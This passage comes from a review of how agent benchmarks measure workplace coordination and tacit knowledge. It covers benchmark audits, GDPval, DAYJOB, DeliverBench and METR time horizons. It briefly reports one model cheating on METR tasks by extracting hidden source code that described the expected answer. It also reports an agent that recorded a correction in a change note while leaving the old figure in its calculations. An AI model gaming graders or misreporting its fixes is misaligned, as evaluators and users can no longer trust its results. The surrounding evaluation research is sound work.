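The evidence that Sepsis Watch depended on the nurses' extra work comes mostly from people involved in the project. Elish (2018) draws on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation, done in collaboration with the team developing the tool. Elish also co-authored the team's own paper, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). This gave Elish good access but less independence. The hospital also did not run the system without the nurses' extra work for comparison. Still, the claim is plausible. Sendak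 and other members of the Duke team write that successful uses of machine learning in routine care are "exceedingly rare", which is hard to explain if accurate predictions are enough.

### Unwritten and unwritable knowledge

These studies often use "tacit" both for knowledge that people could explain but haven't written down and for knowledge that nobody can put into words. Most of their evidence concerns the first kind. An agent can ask for the first kind but not the second, even with full access to a firm's chat and documents.

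Collins argues for the second kind with an example from school algebra. Pupils know that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, and that it doesn't always stand for the same number. Anyone who tried to write down all such rules would end up with something like a list of every past use of *x*, which wouldn't tell a pupil how to use it next time. The joke about instructions for the instructions is similar, since each new explanation also needs interpreting.

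This is a philosophical argument, though, and the laser study doesn't prove it. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the written sources lacked. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was so long that its inductance stopped the laser from working. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw the capacitor on a frame close to the electrode. Nobody had written this down, but it could be explained in a sentence once somebody noticed that it mattered.

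The copier users, by contrast, needed to know which part was the document cover while they were holding the wrong one. Designers can't write an answer in advance for every confusion, but someone standing next to the machine could have told them in a few words.

| What was missing | Example | How an agent might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Something people could say but had not written | Technicians' stories about odd faults (Works in Progress) | Ask, or read the chat if someone told the story there |
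| Something people kept to themselves | Scientists who volunteered nothing (Collins) | Know what to ask, or have information to trade |
| Something nobody had noticed | The position of the capacitor (Physics Today) | Observe a working device, or experiment |
| Something to say only on the spot | Which part was the document cover (Suchman) | See what the user sees, and talk to them |
| A skill that rules may never capture | Using *x* correctly (Collins) | Practise, or learn from many examples |
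| Trust | Nurses relaying an algorithm's warnings (Elish and Watkins) | Earn it, or work through someone who has it |

Trust is different from knowledge. Even if an agent had read everything at Duke, including the staff schedules, a doctor who didn't trust it might still have ignored its message.

A machine may still be able to learn knowledge that people can't write down. Vera and Simon point out that experienced drivers follow a curve without being aware of how they move their arms, yet a program can model what they do. Language models have likewise learned many conventions from examples, without being given the rules. This bears on a 2010 book by Collins, who, according to Taber's review, locates an important part of tacit knowledge in society as a whole and thinks it explains why people can act on their reading of a social context and machines cannot. Models have since learned a good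 deal about social context from text. Researchers have to test how well they would cope with the habits of a particular office, about which there may be hardly any text.

### What a test of repair would need

One item on the coordination checklist is whether anything important changes after an agent has started. To test repair, that change should be an unscripted breakdown. The benchmark builder can plant a fault, but the prompt shouldn't mention it and no error message should say how to fix it. It would be even better if the breakdown could result from the agent's own earlier steps, as it did at the copier. In the merger example, the agent might misread what counts as a service date and send the benefits administrator a plausible but wrong list, and nobody would notice until an employee complained a week later.

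The error also has to affect other people. By then the administrator may have told 30 employees what they are entitled to, so correcting the spreadsheet repairs only a small part of the damage. A grader would have to check whether the agent worked out who had relied on the wrong dates, whether those people now have the right ones, and whether the administrator can carry on. Agents could do this in different ways, so the grader shouldn't require one sequence of steps.

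The agent also needs a history to draw on. Orr's technicians could compare a strange fault with earlier ones, but evaluators usually start each run from a fresh copy of the environment, with no past faults. A benchmark builder could add records of a previous merger and a colleague who remembers what went wrong with it. Some of these accounts should be misleading, since a fault that looks familiar can have a new cause.

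This would test whether an agent can find unwritten knowledge. To test whether it can acquire a skill through practice, evaluators would have to let it attempt similar repairs repeatedly and remember what happened. The runs would no longer be independent, so p^k would not give its chance of succeeding in all k runs. It would make more sense to report how the success rate changes with experience.

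A scripted colleague can tell an agent only what the builder could write into the script. This works for the story of the last merger, but not for a detail, such as the capacitor's position, that nobody has yet noticed is important. To discover such a detail, the agent needs real equipment or a simulation detailed enough to include causes its builder never thought about. These setups are hard to build, which may be one reason so few benchmarks include tacit knowledge.

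## Audits of what agent benchmarks contain

Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only two include tacit knowledge. Theirs is the largest of several 2026 audits of what benchmarks contain rather than how well agents score on them.

### Six organizational dimensions in 522 benchmarks

Barres and colleagues wanted to include the benchmarks that get the most attention in the field. They took 106 from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI's public indices, 321 from papers chosen by major conferences for a talk, a spotlight or an award, and 166 that at least two of five leading AI companies report for their flagship models. Some benchmarks are in more than one group, so the total is 522.

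They looked for six features, or "dimensions", of organized work and recorded three levels of evidence for each. In the merger example, the authority dimension could involve a manager who has to approve any disputed service date. Benchmark builders *mention* authority if they discuss such approvals anywhere in their paper, even as a limitation. They *claim* it if the approval rule is part of the tasks, the environment or the grader. They *measure* it if they report separately how often agents got the approval, or trace failures to missing approvals. If they claim authority but report only an overall success rate, readers can't tell from it whether agents failed to get approval or got the arithmetic wrong.

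The builders mention at least one dimension for 312 of the benchmarks (60%), claim at least one for 118 (23%), and measure at least one for 81 (16%). Many builders therefore know about organizational conditions that their benchmarks leave out.

| Dimension | What it covers | Claimed by prominent benchmarks (of 522) | Claimed by organizational and game benchmarks (of 523) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | Whether the task depends on other people's activities | 19 (4%) | 165 (32%) |
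| Information structure | Who holds the knowledge, whether sources agree, and whether anyone can put it into words | 66 (13%) | 272 (52%) |
| Authority structure | Who may request, decide, approve or override | 27 (5%) | 86 (16%) |
| Temporal structure | When and in what order things must happen | 34 (7%) | 176 (34%) |
| Incentive structure | Whether people want different things, and what their actions cost them | 44 (8%) | 194 (37%) |
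| Environmental dynamism | Whether conditions change during the work | 45 (9%) | 179 (34%) |
| At least one | | 118 (23%) | 402 (77%) |

Even 23% overstates the share of benchmarks that resemble an office. Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a vending machine business, counts towards three dimensions because it has hostile suppliers and late deliveries, but it has no colleagues, managers or approvals. Of the 44 benchmarks said to include incentives, the incentives come from an attacker in 12 and from someone to negotiate with in only three. Information structure usually means documents that contradict each other, and colleagues hold the missing knowledge in only four benchmarks.

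All 27 benchmarks that include authority use formal authority, the right to decide that comes with a position or contract. In 11 of them, it takes the form of a written policy. None includes what economists call real authority, which belongs to whoever effectively makes the decision, partly because they know more. For example, a benefits administrator has real authority if the manager always follows their advice.

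The checklist from the field studies also includes whether coordinating badly lowers the score. Counting each dimension of each benchmark separately, there are 235 claims, and the builders describe a grader that checks the outcome for only 88 (37%). Barres and colleagues treat this figure as exploratory because papers often omit details of grading.

The number of benchmarks presented as covering at least one dimension rose from one of the 49 from before 2023 to 42 of the 129 (33%) from January to October 2026. Part of the increase comes from the indices, which now favour tests of agents.

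To see whether richer tests exist outside the prominent group, Barres and colleagues also coded 523 conference papers whose titles and abstracts suggested an organization or a game. The share claiming a dimension rises to 77%, but many of these are games. Of the 272 with information structure, another player holds the missing knowledge in 72, and colleagues or other members of an organization hold it in only 19. Researchers have therefore built many tests with some organizational feature, but few are prominent, and few include a coworker who knows something the agent needs.

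### Occupations and public services

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the US labour market. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to occupations and skills in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in their jobs.

Programming dominates the benchmarks, although computer and mathematical occupations account for 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues class 88% of management work as digital, yet management makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work makes up 0.3%. The benchmarks mostly test skills in getting information and working with computers, and rarely test those in O\*NET's broad category "Interacting with Others".

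OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws tasks from 44 occupations, and no benchmark in Wang's sample covers a wider range of occupations and skills. However, Barres and colleagues find none of their six dimensions in it. Both results can be right, because a task can come from a manager's job without involving anybody the manager works with. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish tasks that are relevant to a job from tasks that represent it. Wang's measure of complexity counts steps but leaves out interdependence, which the team found too hard to estimate from task descriptions.

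Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues apply a stricter standard, based on theories of public administration, in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*. They looked for benchmarks with realistic tasks from public-sector work, linked into processes in which one task's output feeds the next. Benchmark builders also had to report cost and fairness. A keyword search found 1,312 papers, of which 518 present agent benchmarks. Of those, 308 are realistic, 94 are also process-based, and eight of the 94 also concern the public sector. None of the 518 meets every criterion.

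The zero depends heavily on fairness, which only 1.9% of the 518 report and which has little to do with coordination. The share of process-based benchmarks, 22.6%, is more relevant here. It measures something different from the 23% in the larger audit, so it doesn't confirm that figure. Rystrøm and colleagues count linked stages that one agent completes alone, and their model example is a five-stage hacking test. Barres and colleagues exclude an agent's own steps and require another actor.

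### How reliable the coding is

All three teams used language models for the labelling. Barres and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 each paper and their definitions, and required a word-for-word quotation for every positive label. They then searched the paper for the quotation and dropped the label if it wasn't there. This removes labels based on invented quotations, but the model could still have misread a real one.

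Barres and colleagues ran the coding again for 40 benchmarks, and the two runs agreed on 94% of the labels for claims. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, because the model could make the same mistake in both runs. Even as a test of consistency, it may be easy to pass, since only about 7.5% of all possible claims in the main sample are positive. If the 94% includes cases where both runs found nothing, two coders who labelled at random at that rate would agree 86% of the time. Barres and colleagues refined their definitions by comparing the model's output with papers, but they don't report how often people would agree with the final labels.

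In the public-sector audit, Rystrøm and colleagues labelled 54 papers themselves. On a checked subset, the model marked 27.3% as process-based, while people marked 8.8%. If the same ratio held for the whole sample, the 94 realistic, process-based benchmarks would shrink to about 30, though the researchers did not pick the 54 papers at random. Wang and colleagues found closer agreement, about 90% between two people and the model on 90 examples, but recognizing an accounting task is probably easier than deciding whether its parts depend on each other.

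The model may also have undercounted, because it read the papers rather than the test environments, and a paper may not say that a grader checks for a manager's approval. Since errors are possible in both directions, the exact figure of 23% is not very reliable. The counts for colleagues are more reliable, because a builder who simulated coworkers would almost certainly say so.

Two of the four people who wrote the largest audit work at Mercor, which created CoworkerBench and so has an interest in the conclusion that other benchmarks lack organizations. One of them also led the work on τ²-bench, a customer-service test in the sample. They disclose this and coded τ²-bench the same way as the other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues, who work at universities, used a different sample and classification and also found that interaction with others is nearly absent, which gives the conclusion some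 independent support.

### Stating what a score supports

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose a way to examine one benchmark at a time. They want its builders to report three things:

1. **The work activity** that the tasks stand for, such as inspection or coordination. An occupation is too broad, because it contains many activities, and a component skill such as summarizing is too narrow.
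2. **The tested setting**, which includes the materials, the tools, the limits of the agent's role and the stage of the workflow.
3. **The work product**, meaning what the agent leaves for the next person, and which parts of it the grader checks.

They apply this to a GDPval task in which the agent plays a federal grants manager and creates a tool for assessing how risky an applicant is. The task is mainly inspection and design, and counts as record-keeping only to the extent that later reviewers could use the tool. The prompt specifies the role, context, reference materials and form of the deliverable. An expert scores the result by comparing it with a human professional's.

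Nobody uses the tool to review a grant, and the test has no approval record, filing step or revision history. Hua and colleagues conclude that the score supports a claim about producing a specified compliance document, not about grant administration as a whole. GDPval's public part also has only five tasks per occupation.

A test of coordination would require a different product from the agent. Hua and colleagues suggest that this product should show who is responsible for what, which pieces depend on each other, what is still blocked and who receives the work next. In the merger example, the agent would have to hand over the file of dates, list the disputed ones, name the person who must decide them and warn that the benefits administrator is waiting.

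GDPval's builders already report most of these limits, but better reporting doesn't add any coordination to a test. Patwardhan and colleagues write that their prompts give a task's full context, which in real life often takes effort to work out. They also exclude tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people. Reading a GDPval score as the share of a job that AI can do goes beyond what they claim.

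### What the agent receives in advance

GDPval is the clearest example of a test that gives the agent its context. Requests in its public set average 337 words, and three quarters of the tasks come with at most one reference file. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a task for reporters in which the agent edits a story from an already assembled packet of sources. Reporters most want to delegate checking facts across sources, but that work is largely done before the agent starts.

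In October 2025, experts rated 47.6% of the best model's GDPval deliverables as equal to or better than a professional's. By May 2026, Li and colleagues reported scores above 70 and described the benchmark as close to saturation. Models have become good at this kind of work when someone else has prepared the task. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance fell when they gave models less context.

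*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used real freelance projects. Here too, the agent works alone with the relevant materials. Freelance work suits this format because clients who hire outsiders usually have to write down what they want. The best agent in the paper had an automation rate of 2.5%. That figure is too old to describe current models, but it shows that a low score doesn't mean a benchmark tests coordination.

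*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives agents short requests with many files. Healthcare requests average 49 words and come with about 20 files. Finance requests average 81 words and come with 26 files. In one finance task, a colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out that day. Someone has entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. The agent has to find the error in 13 files, recommend delaying the reports and avoid flagging correct prices as wrong.

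This covers more of the coordination checklist than GDPval does, because sources conflict, nobody says which one prevails, and the person asking can be wrong. But the instructions tell the agent not to ask for clarification, and reviewers checked that the files are sufficient. In another task, a bank memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%, and the agent also receives a screenshot of a later chat message in which the chief financial officer raises it to 5.25%. The agent has to notice that the rate changed, but it doesn't have to work out that the chief financial officer was the person to ask.

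In September 2026 the best model on DAYJOB, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. DAYJOB tasks are about twice as long as GDPval's, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, typically around 50, so the gap between the two benchmarks' scores doesn't isolate the effect of missing context. An agent that met each of 50 independent criteria 97% of the time would pass 22% of attempts. When Finley and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria, the same model passed 62.4% in healthcare and 58.3% in finance.

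In October, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) extended the benchmark to tax, and the best model passed 10.8% of attempts at a 95% threshold. One client asks whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date qualifies for a tax exclusion, but she would lose it if the sale were delayed past August 2027. OpenAI's Astra missed this deadline in all five attempts, and Opus mentioned it in all five. A good adviser would raise the deadline unprompted and might also ask how likely a delay was. The test covers only whether the model raises the deadline.

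*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds 11 professional projects, with 150 subtasks, in which the situation changes as the agent works. The agent receives 64% of the input files after it has started. Simulated clients and reviewers respond to its submissions at set points. Later subtasks use the agent's own earlier files, so its mistakes carry forward, much as they did for Suchman's copier users.

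| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it has to work out | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Full context and usually at most one file | How to produce the deliverable | Nobody |
| Remote Labor Index | The materials for a freelance project | How to produce the deliverable | Nobody |
| DAYJOB | A short request and many files, some irrelevant or outdated | Its role, which files matter and whether the request rests on a mistake | Nobody, and the agent may not ask |
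| DeliverBench | A brief, a series of subtasks and new files on a schedule | Which of its earlier work a change affects | Simulated clients and reviewers at set points |

Claude Opus 5 had the best final result on DeliverBench, 65.0 out of 100. All seven systems scored between 11.3 and 18.5 points lower on the final package than on their individual submissions. The final grade includes extra requirements, such as agreement between files, so poor upkeep doesn't explain the whole drop, but it clearly explains some of it. In one project, a client corrected a payment from 4,841.5 to 4,249.2 (in units of 10,000 yuan). The agent recorded the correction in a change note, which would have made the problem look fixed, but left the old figure in the schedule that fed its calculations.

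In one project, Claude failed to submit a workbook for a subtask, noticed during the next subtask that later analysis depended on it, and rebuilt it with 3,327 transactions. Claude then got the highest final score on that project. But nobody else had relied on the missing file in the meantime, so Claude had no one to warn.

Liu and colleagues, who built DeliverBench, compare 14 benchmarks on features such as these. Only DeliverBench has every feature, which is unsurprising because they chose the features. They are right, though, that GDPval and DAYJOB have neither new inputs during a task nor later tasks that use the agent's earlier work.

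### What job descriptions leave out

Several of these researchers rely on O\*NET to define what work consists of. Patwardhan and colleagues checked their tasks against it, and Wang and colleagues used it to measure coverage. Hua and colleagues sorted 12,464 of its task statements into 18 activities and classified only 603 (4.8%) as coordination. A benchmark builder who sampled tasks in proportion would make about one in 20 a coordination task and could call the result representative.

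The figure may be low because O\*NET, which describes occupations as lists of tasks, also leaves out invisible coordination work. An entry for a print operator could easily list operating the machine but omit refilling a colleague's paper tray.

The sorting probably lowered the figure too. Each statement got only one label, so much of what Strauss and Gerson would call articulation work was counted under other labels. Allocating resources counts as administration, which has 1,517 statements, and some repair presumably counts as troubleshooting, which has 902. Hua and colleagues also removed statements that were mainly about routine clerical work, which may have excluded some of what Strauss's secretaries did.

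When Hua and colleagues applied the same labels to ESCO, a European database, the share for coordination was 8.7%. ESCO lists skills and competences rather than tasks, and changing the kind of list was enough to nearly double the share. Neither figure measures time, so they can't be compared directly with the estimate that software developers spend over half their time communicating, and they don't support the idea that coordination is a twentieth of anyone's job.

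However, "Interacting with Others" is one of O\*NET's four broad categories of activity, which is how Wang and colleagues could tell that benchmarks neglect it. If the database does understate coordination, the real gap between benchmarks and jobs is wider than the one they found.

### Coordination as a structure or as continuous work

The largest audit, by Barres and colleagues, uses a taxonomy of the conditions an agent faces, such as who holds a piece of information and who may approve a decision. An ethnographer could accept every count and still object to what the audit counts, because Strauss sees coordination as the effort people make to keep remaking those arrangements while they work.

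A model that codes benchmarks from papers can code only the arrangements that the builders wrote down. Similarly, someone who coded the print shop's official procedures would find temporal structure and formal authority, but would miss that the printers covered for each other.

Barres and colleagues partly answer this. They count handoffs and delegation within a task, and they have a category for roles that change during the task, though only one prominent benchmark falls into it. But they count a change as environmental dynamism only if the agent did not cause it. If an agent persuaded two colleagues to swap jobs so that the dates could go out on time, it would be doing articulation work in Strauss's sense, yet the swap would not count as environmental dynamism.

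The objection does little to weaken the audit's finding that prominent benchmarks include almost no colleagues. An agent can't renegotiate anything with colleagues who don't exist, so their absence is a shortcoming on either view of coordination. The objection matters more for benchmarks that do claim to cover a dimension of coordination. An agent might face a manager, a deadline and two conflicting documents and still need only to look up the right rule. Someone would have to watch the agent work to find out whether it has to keep adjusting to other people.

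## Tests that rank agents by the length of task they complete

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because 60% on one set of tasks may be a greater achievement than 90% on another. METR, a nonprofit research organization, ranks agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure, called the *time horizon*. A longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean that an agent can coordinate with people, because a person can spend 16 hours on a task without speaking to anybody.

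### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours and a fourth gives up, the length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4 hours.

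The 170 tasks in the 2025 paper include picking out the shell script among four file names (3 seconds) and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies (8 hours), and some take longer. An agent attempts each task several times, and software checks whether each attempt succeeded.

Agents fail more often on longer tasks. To summarize this, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to each agent's results:

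p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the length of the task. Fitting the model finds the h and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because the two logarithms cancel and p is 50% when t equals h.

For an example with invented numbers, suppose the fit gives an agent a horizon h of 4 hours and a slope β of 0.7, using logarithms to base 2. Each doubling of task length then lowers the value inside σ by 0.7:

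| Task length (invented example) | log₂ h − log₂ t | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −1 | 33% |
| 16 hours | −2 | 20% |

This agent's 80% time horizon is about 1 hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. In the 2025 paper, agents' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

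An agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours can succeed every time on some 4-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of current results, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

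The horizon also isn't the time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Measurements up to November 2026

In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had the longest horizon, about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. As agents improved, METR ran short of tasks they couldn't do. Most tasks in the original calculation took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR therefore released Time Horizon 1.1, which kept the method but added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, for a total of 228 tasks.

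The estimates for the strongest models are still very uncertain:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, if cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
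| GPT-5.6 Sol, if cheating runs are discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, if cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The intervals are wide because the suite has few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 estimated to take more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

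METR's (2026) tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a result can depend on what the grader accepts. In June, METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it doesn't consider any of its three estimates for the model robust.

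In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results from a newer suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This second-hand figure has no error bar, so it is weaker evidence than the estimates in the table, but it fits the trend.

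The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks address part of what the older suite lacked, since no simple test can settle whether an evaluation is useful. A researcher designing an evaluation at work would normally also ask colleagues what they need it for, but neither task is described as including that step.

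### Self-contained tasks and newcomers' times

METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real jobs. It makes them self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both people and agents. Thomas Kwa writes in a January 2026 note for METR that none of them involves a multi-turn interaction with a human. Kwa and colleagues also note in the 2025 paper that the tasks seldom penalize a single mistake and that the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. The suite therefore leaves out nearly every kind of coordination on the field-study checklist that requires a colleague.

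The people METR times also lack context, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use but that isn't in the task description and that most outside experts don't know. Someone who maintains a software package, for example, remembers its earlier bugs and knows whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough fix. Much of this is the kind of unwritten knowledge that Orr's photocopier technicians passed on in stories.

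Kwa and colleagues tested how much context matters using five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. They compared the times of the repository's maintainers with those of outside contractors:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Result of the contractor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | Ready to merge |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | Needed changes before merging |
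| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (on a slight variant) | Ready to merge |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | Could be merged despite small flaws |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten files, yet three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) failed all of roughly 30 attempts at it. Across the issues, the contractors' times predicted the models' results better than the maintainers' times did. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a time horizon may correspond better to the labour of someone new to the work.

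Dividing every published horizon by 5 or 18 would be wrong, because METR chose most of its tasks for needing little context, and an insider would have less of an advantage on them. The comparison also covers only four timed pairs and models that are now old. But it shows why a manager shouldn't equate an agent's 8-hour horizon with an experienced employee's working day. METR gives the same warning, and compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in 2 hours.

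Even newcomers' times include some work besides the task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. They had complete instructions at hand, which made this orientation much easier than having to find out which colleague has them.

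### The 16 messiness factors

To find out how much tidy tasks flatter agents, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work harder. They gave each task one point per feature, which produces a *messiness* score from 0 to 16. Few of the features have to do with other people:

| Factor | When a task gets the point | Does it concern other people? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-life source | It represents or comes from a real problem that nobody has simplified | Not necessarily |
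| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something the agent can't easily replenish | No |
| Not easily resettable | The agent can't easily return to the starting state | No |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker practitioner would be fairly likely to do permanent damage early on | Not necessarily |
| Dynamic environment | Important conditions change even if the agent does nothing | Possibly, if people cause the changes |
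| Difficult counterfactuals | It is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect | Possibly |
| Not purely automatic scoring | Software alone can't score the result | Only as graders |
| Implicit requirements | The result must serve an unstated purpose, and the scoring checks this | Indirectly, through what the requester wants |
| Unclear scoring | Missing information about the scoring makes the best action uncertain | Indirectly |
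| Exploited weaknesses | Other agents or programs take advantage of poor choices | Yes, as opponents |
| No means of checking | The task provides no way to check the answer along the way | No |
| Real-time coordination | The agent must coordinate with other agents or services, or run several processes at once | Yes, but parallel programs are enough |
| Self-modification | The agent must change itself, its code or its tools | No |
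| Self-improvement | The agent must permanently improve its own general performance | No |
| Information seeking | The agent must gather information it couldn't have known in advance | Possibly, but METR's example is probing an unfamiliar system |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty | Not necessarily |

Only two of the messiness factors' definitions refer to other agents. One is about opponents, and a task can meet the other without involving anyone else. No factor covers getting approval, persuading someone, or finding out which colleague knows something. A task could therefore get a high messiness score and have no organizational difficulty in Barres and colleagues' sense.

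The tasks also score low on METR's own measure of messiness, averaging 3.2, with none above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Their success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each additional point on the messiness score. If that pattern continued, their success rate on a task scoring 12 would be about 70 percentage points lower than on a task of average messiness. But METR had no tasks that messy, so this extrapolation is untested.

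Performance improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones, though. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates for both rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. The comparison covers models roughly from GPT-4 to o3 and may not hold for current ones. METR picked factors it expected to be hard for the models of the time, and warns that adjustments based on them may work less well for much later models.

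One small experiment suggests caution about treating messiness as a single quantity. Kwa and colleagues altered a task that involves searching a set of folders for a fact in a report. They made the file and folder names meaningless and no longer said which report to look in. People's time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. With the original wording, o1 often searched for the report's name exactly as the prompt gave it, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely. An obstacle that slows people down can therefore help an agent, so researchers can't predict how adding colleagues to a test would affect agents just by asking which tasks people find messy.

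### Whether the messier tasks should be the headline

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR publicized the wrong result. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and METR itself regards messiness as one way its tasks differ from real work. Witkin sees a strong case for making this low success rate the main finding, and thinks it would have had far less impact than the rising time horizons did.

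Witkin is right that the headline figure describes unusually tidy work. But messier tasks in the suite also tend to be longer, so the 30% ceiling reflects length as well as messiness. The estimate of 8 points per factor is a better measure of the effect of messiness because it allows for length. Witkin also calls the messier half the most realistic, but that is true only within this suite, where a task in that half can have a handful of the 16 features and involve no people. Using the result for that half as the headline figure would have given readers a more conservative estimate, but it still wouldn't have measured coordination.

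METR had not commented on Witkin's arguments when the article appeared. In the paper, Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the trend than to any single horizon, and Kwa repeats this in the January 2026 note for METR. Kwa says people often overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support, but still stands by the long-run doubling time. If messiness lowers every model's results by a similar amount, it changes the height of the curve much more than its slope.

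Witkin doubts the slope too, because of how METR timed people. METR recruited the contractors mainly through its own network, had only about three successful timings per task, and paid by the hour with bonuses for speed and success. Witkin suspects that hourly pay made people slower. If METR had timed specialists familiar with the work, their times might have been shorter, with a much larger reduction on long tasks than on short ones, which would make progress look slower.

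Some of METR's choices push in the opposite direction. Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter, since people fail more often on the hard ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results in several ways to see how much such choices matter. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between the people timed would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

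This answers much of Witkin's criticism of the trend, but not all of it. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the doubling time could change. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have no usable human timings and use an expert's estimate instead. Kwa acknowledges in a note for METR that most of the longer tasks are in this group, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

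Another critique, *How to game the METR plot*, argues that the steady trend follows almost automatically from the choice of a logistic curve. This seems too strong. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the calculation doesn't use the models' release dates, so nothing in it forces horizons to rise steadily over time. But they also find that the scale is uneven. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

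Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning tasks, but grew at similar rates. Horizons for coordination could also start lower and grow just as fast, but someone would have to measure them, because none of those domains involves getting information or approval from a colleague.

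### What a horizon means for handing over work

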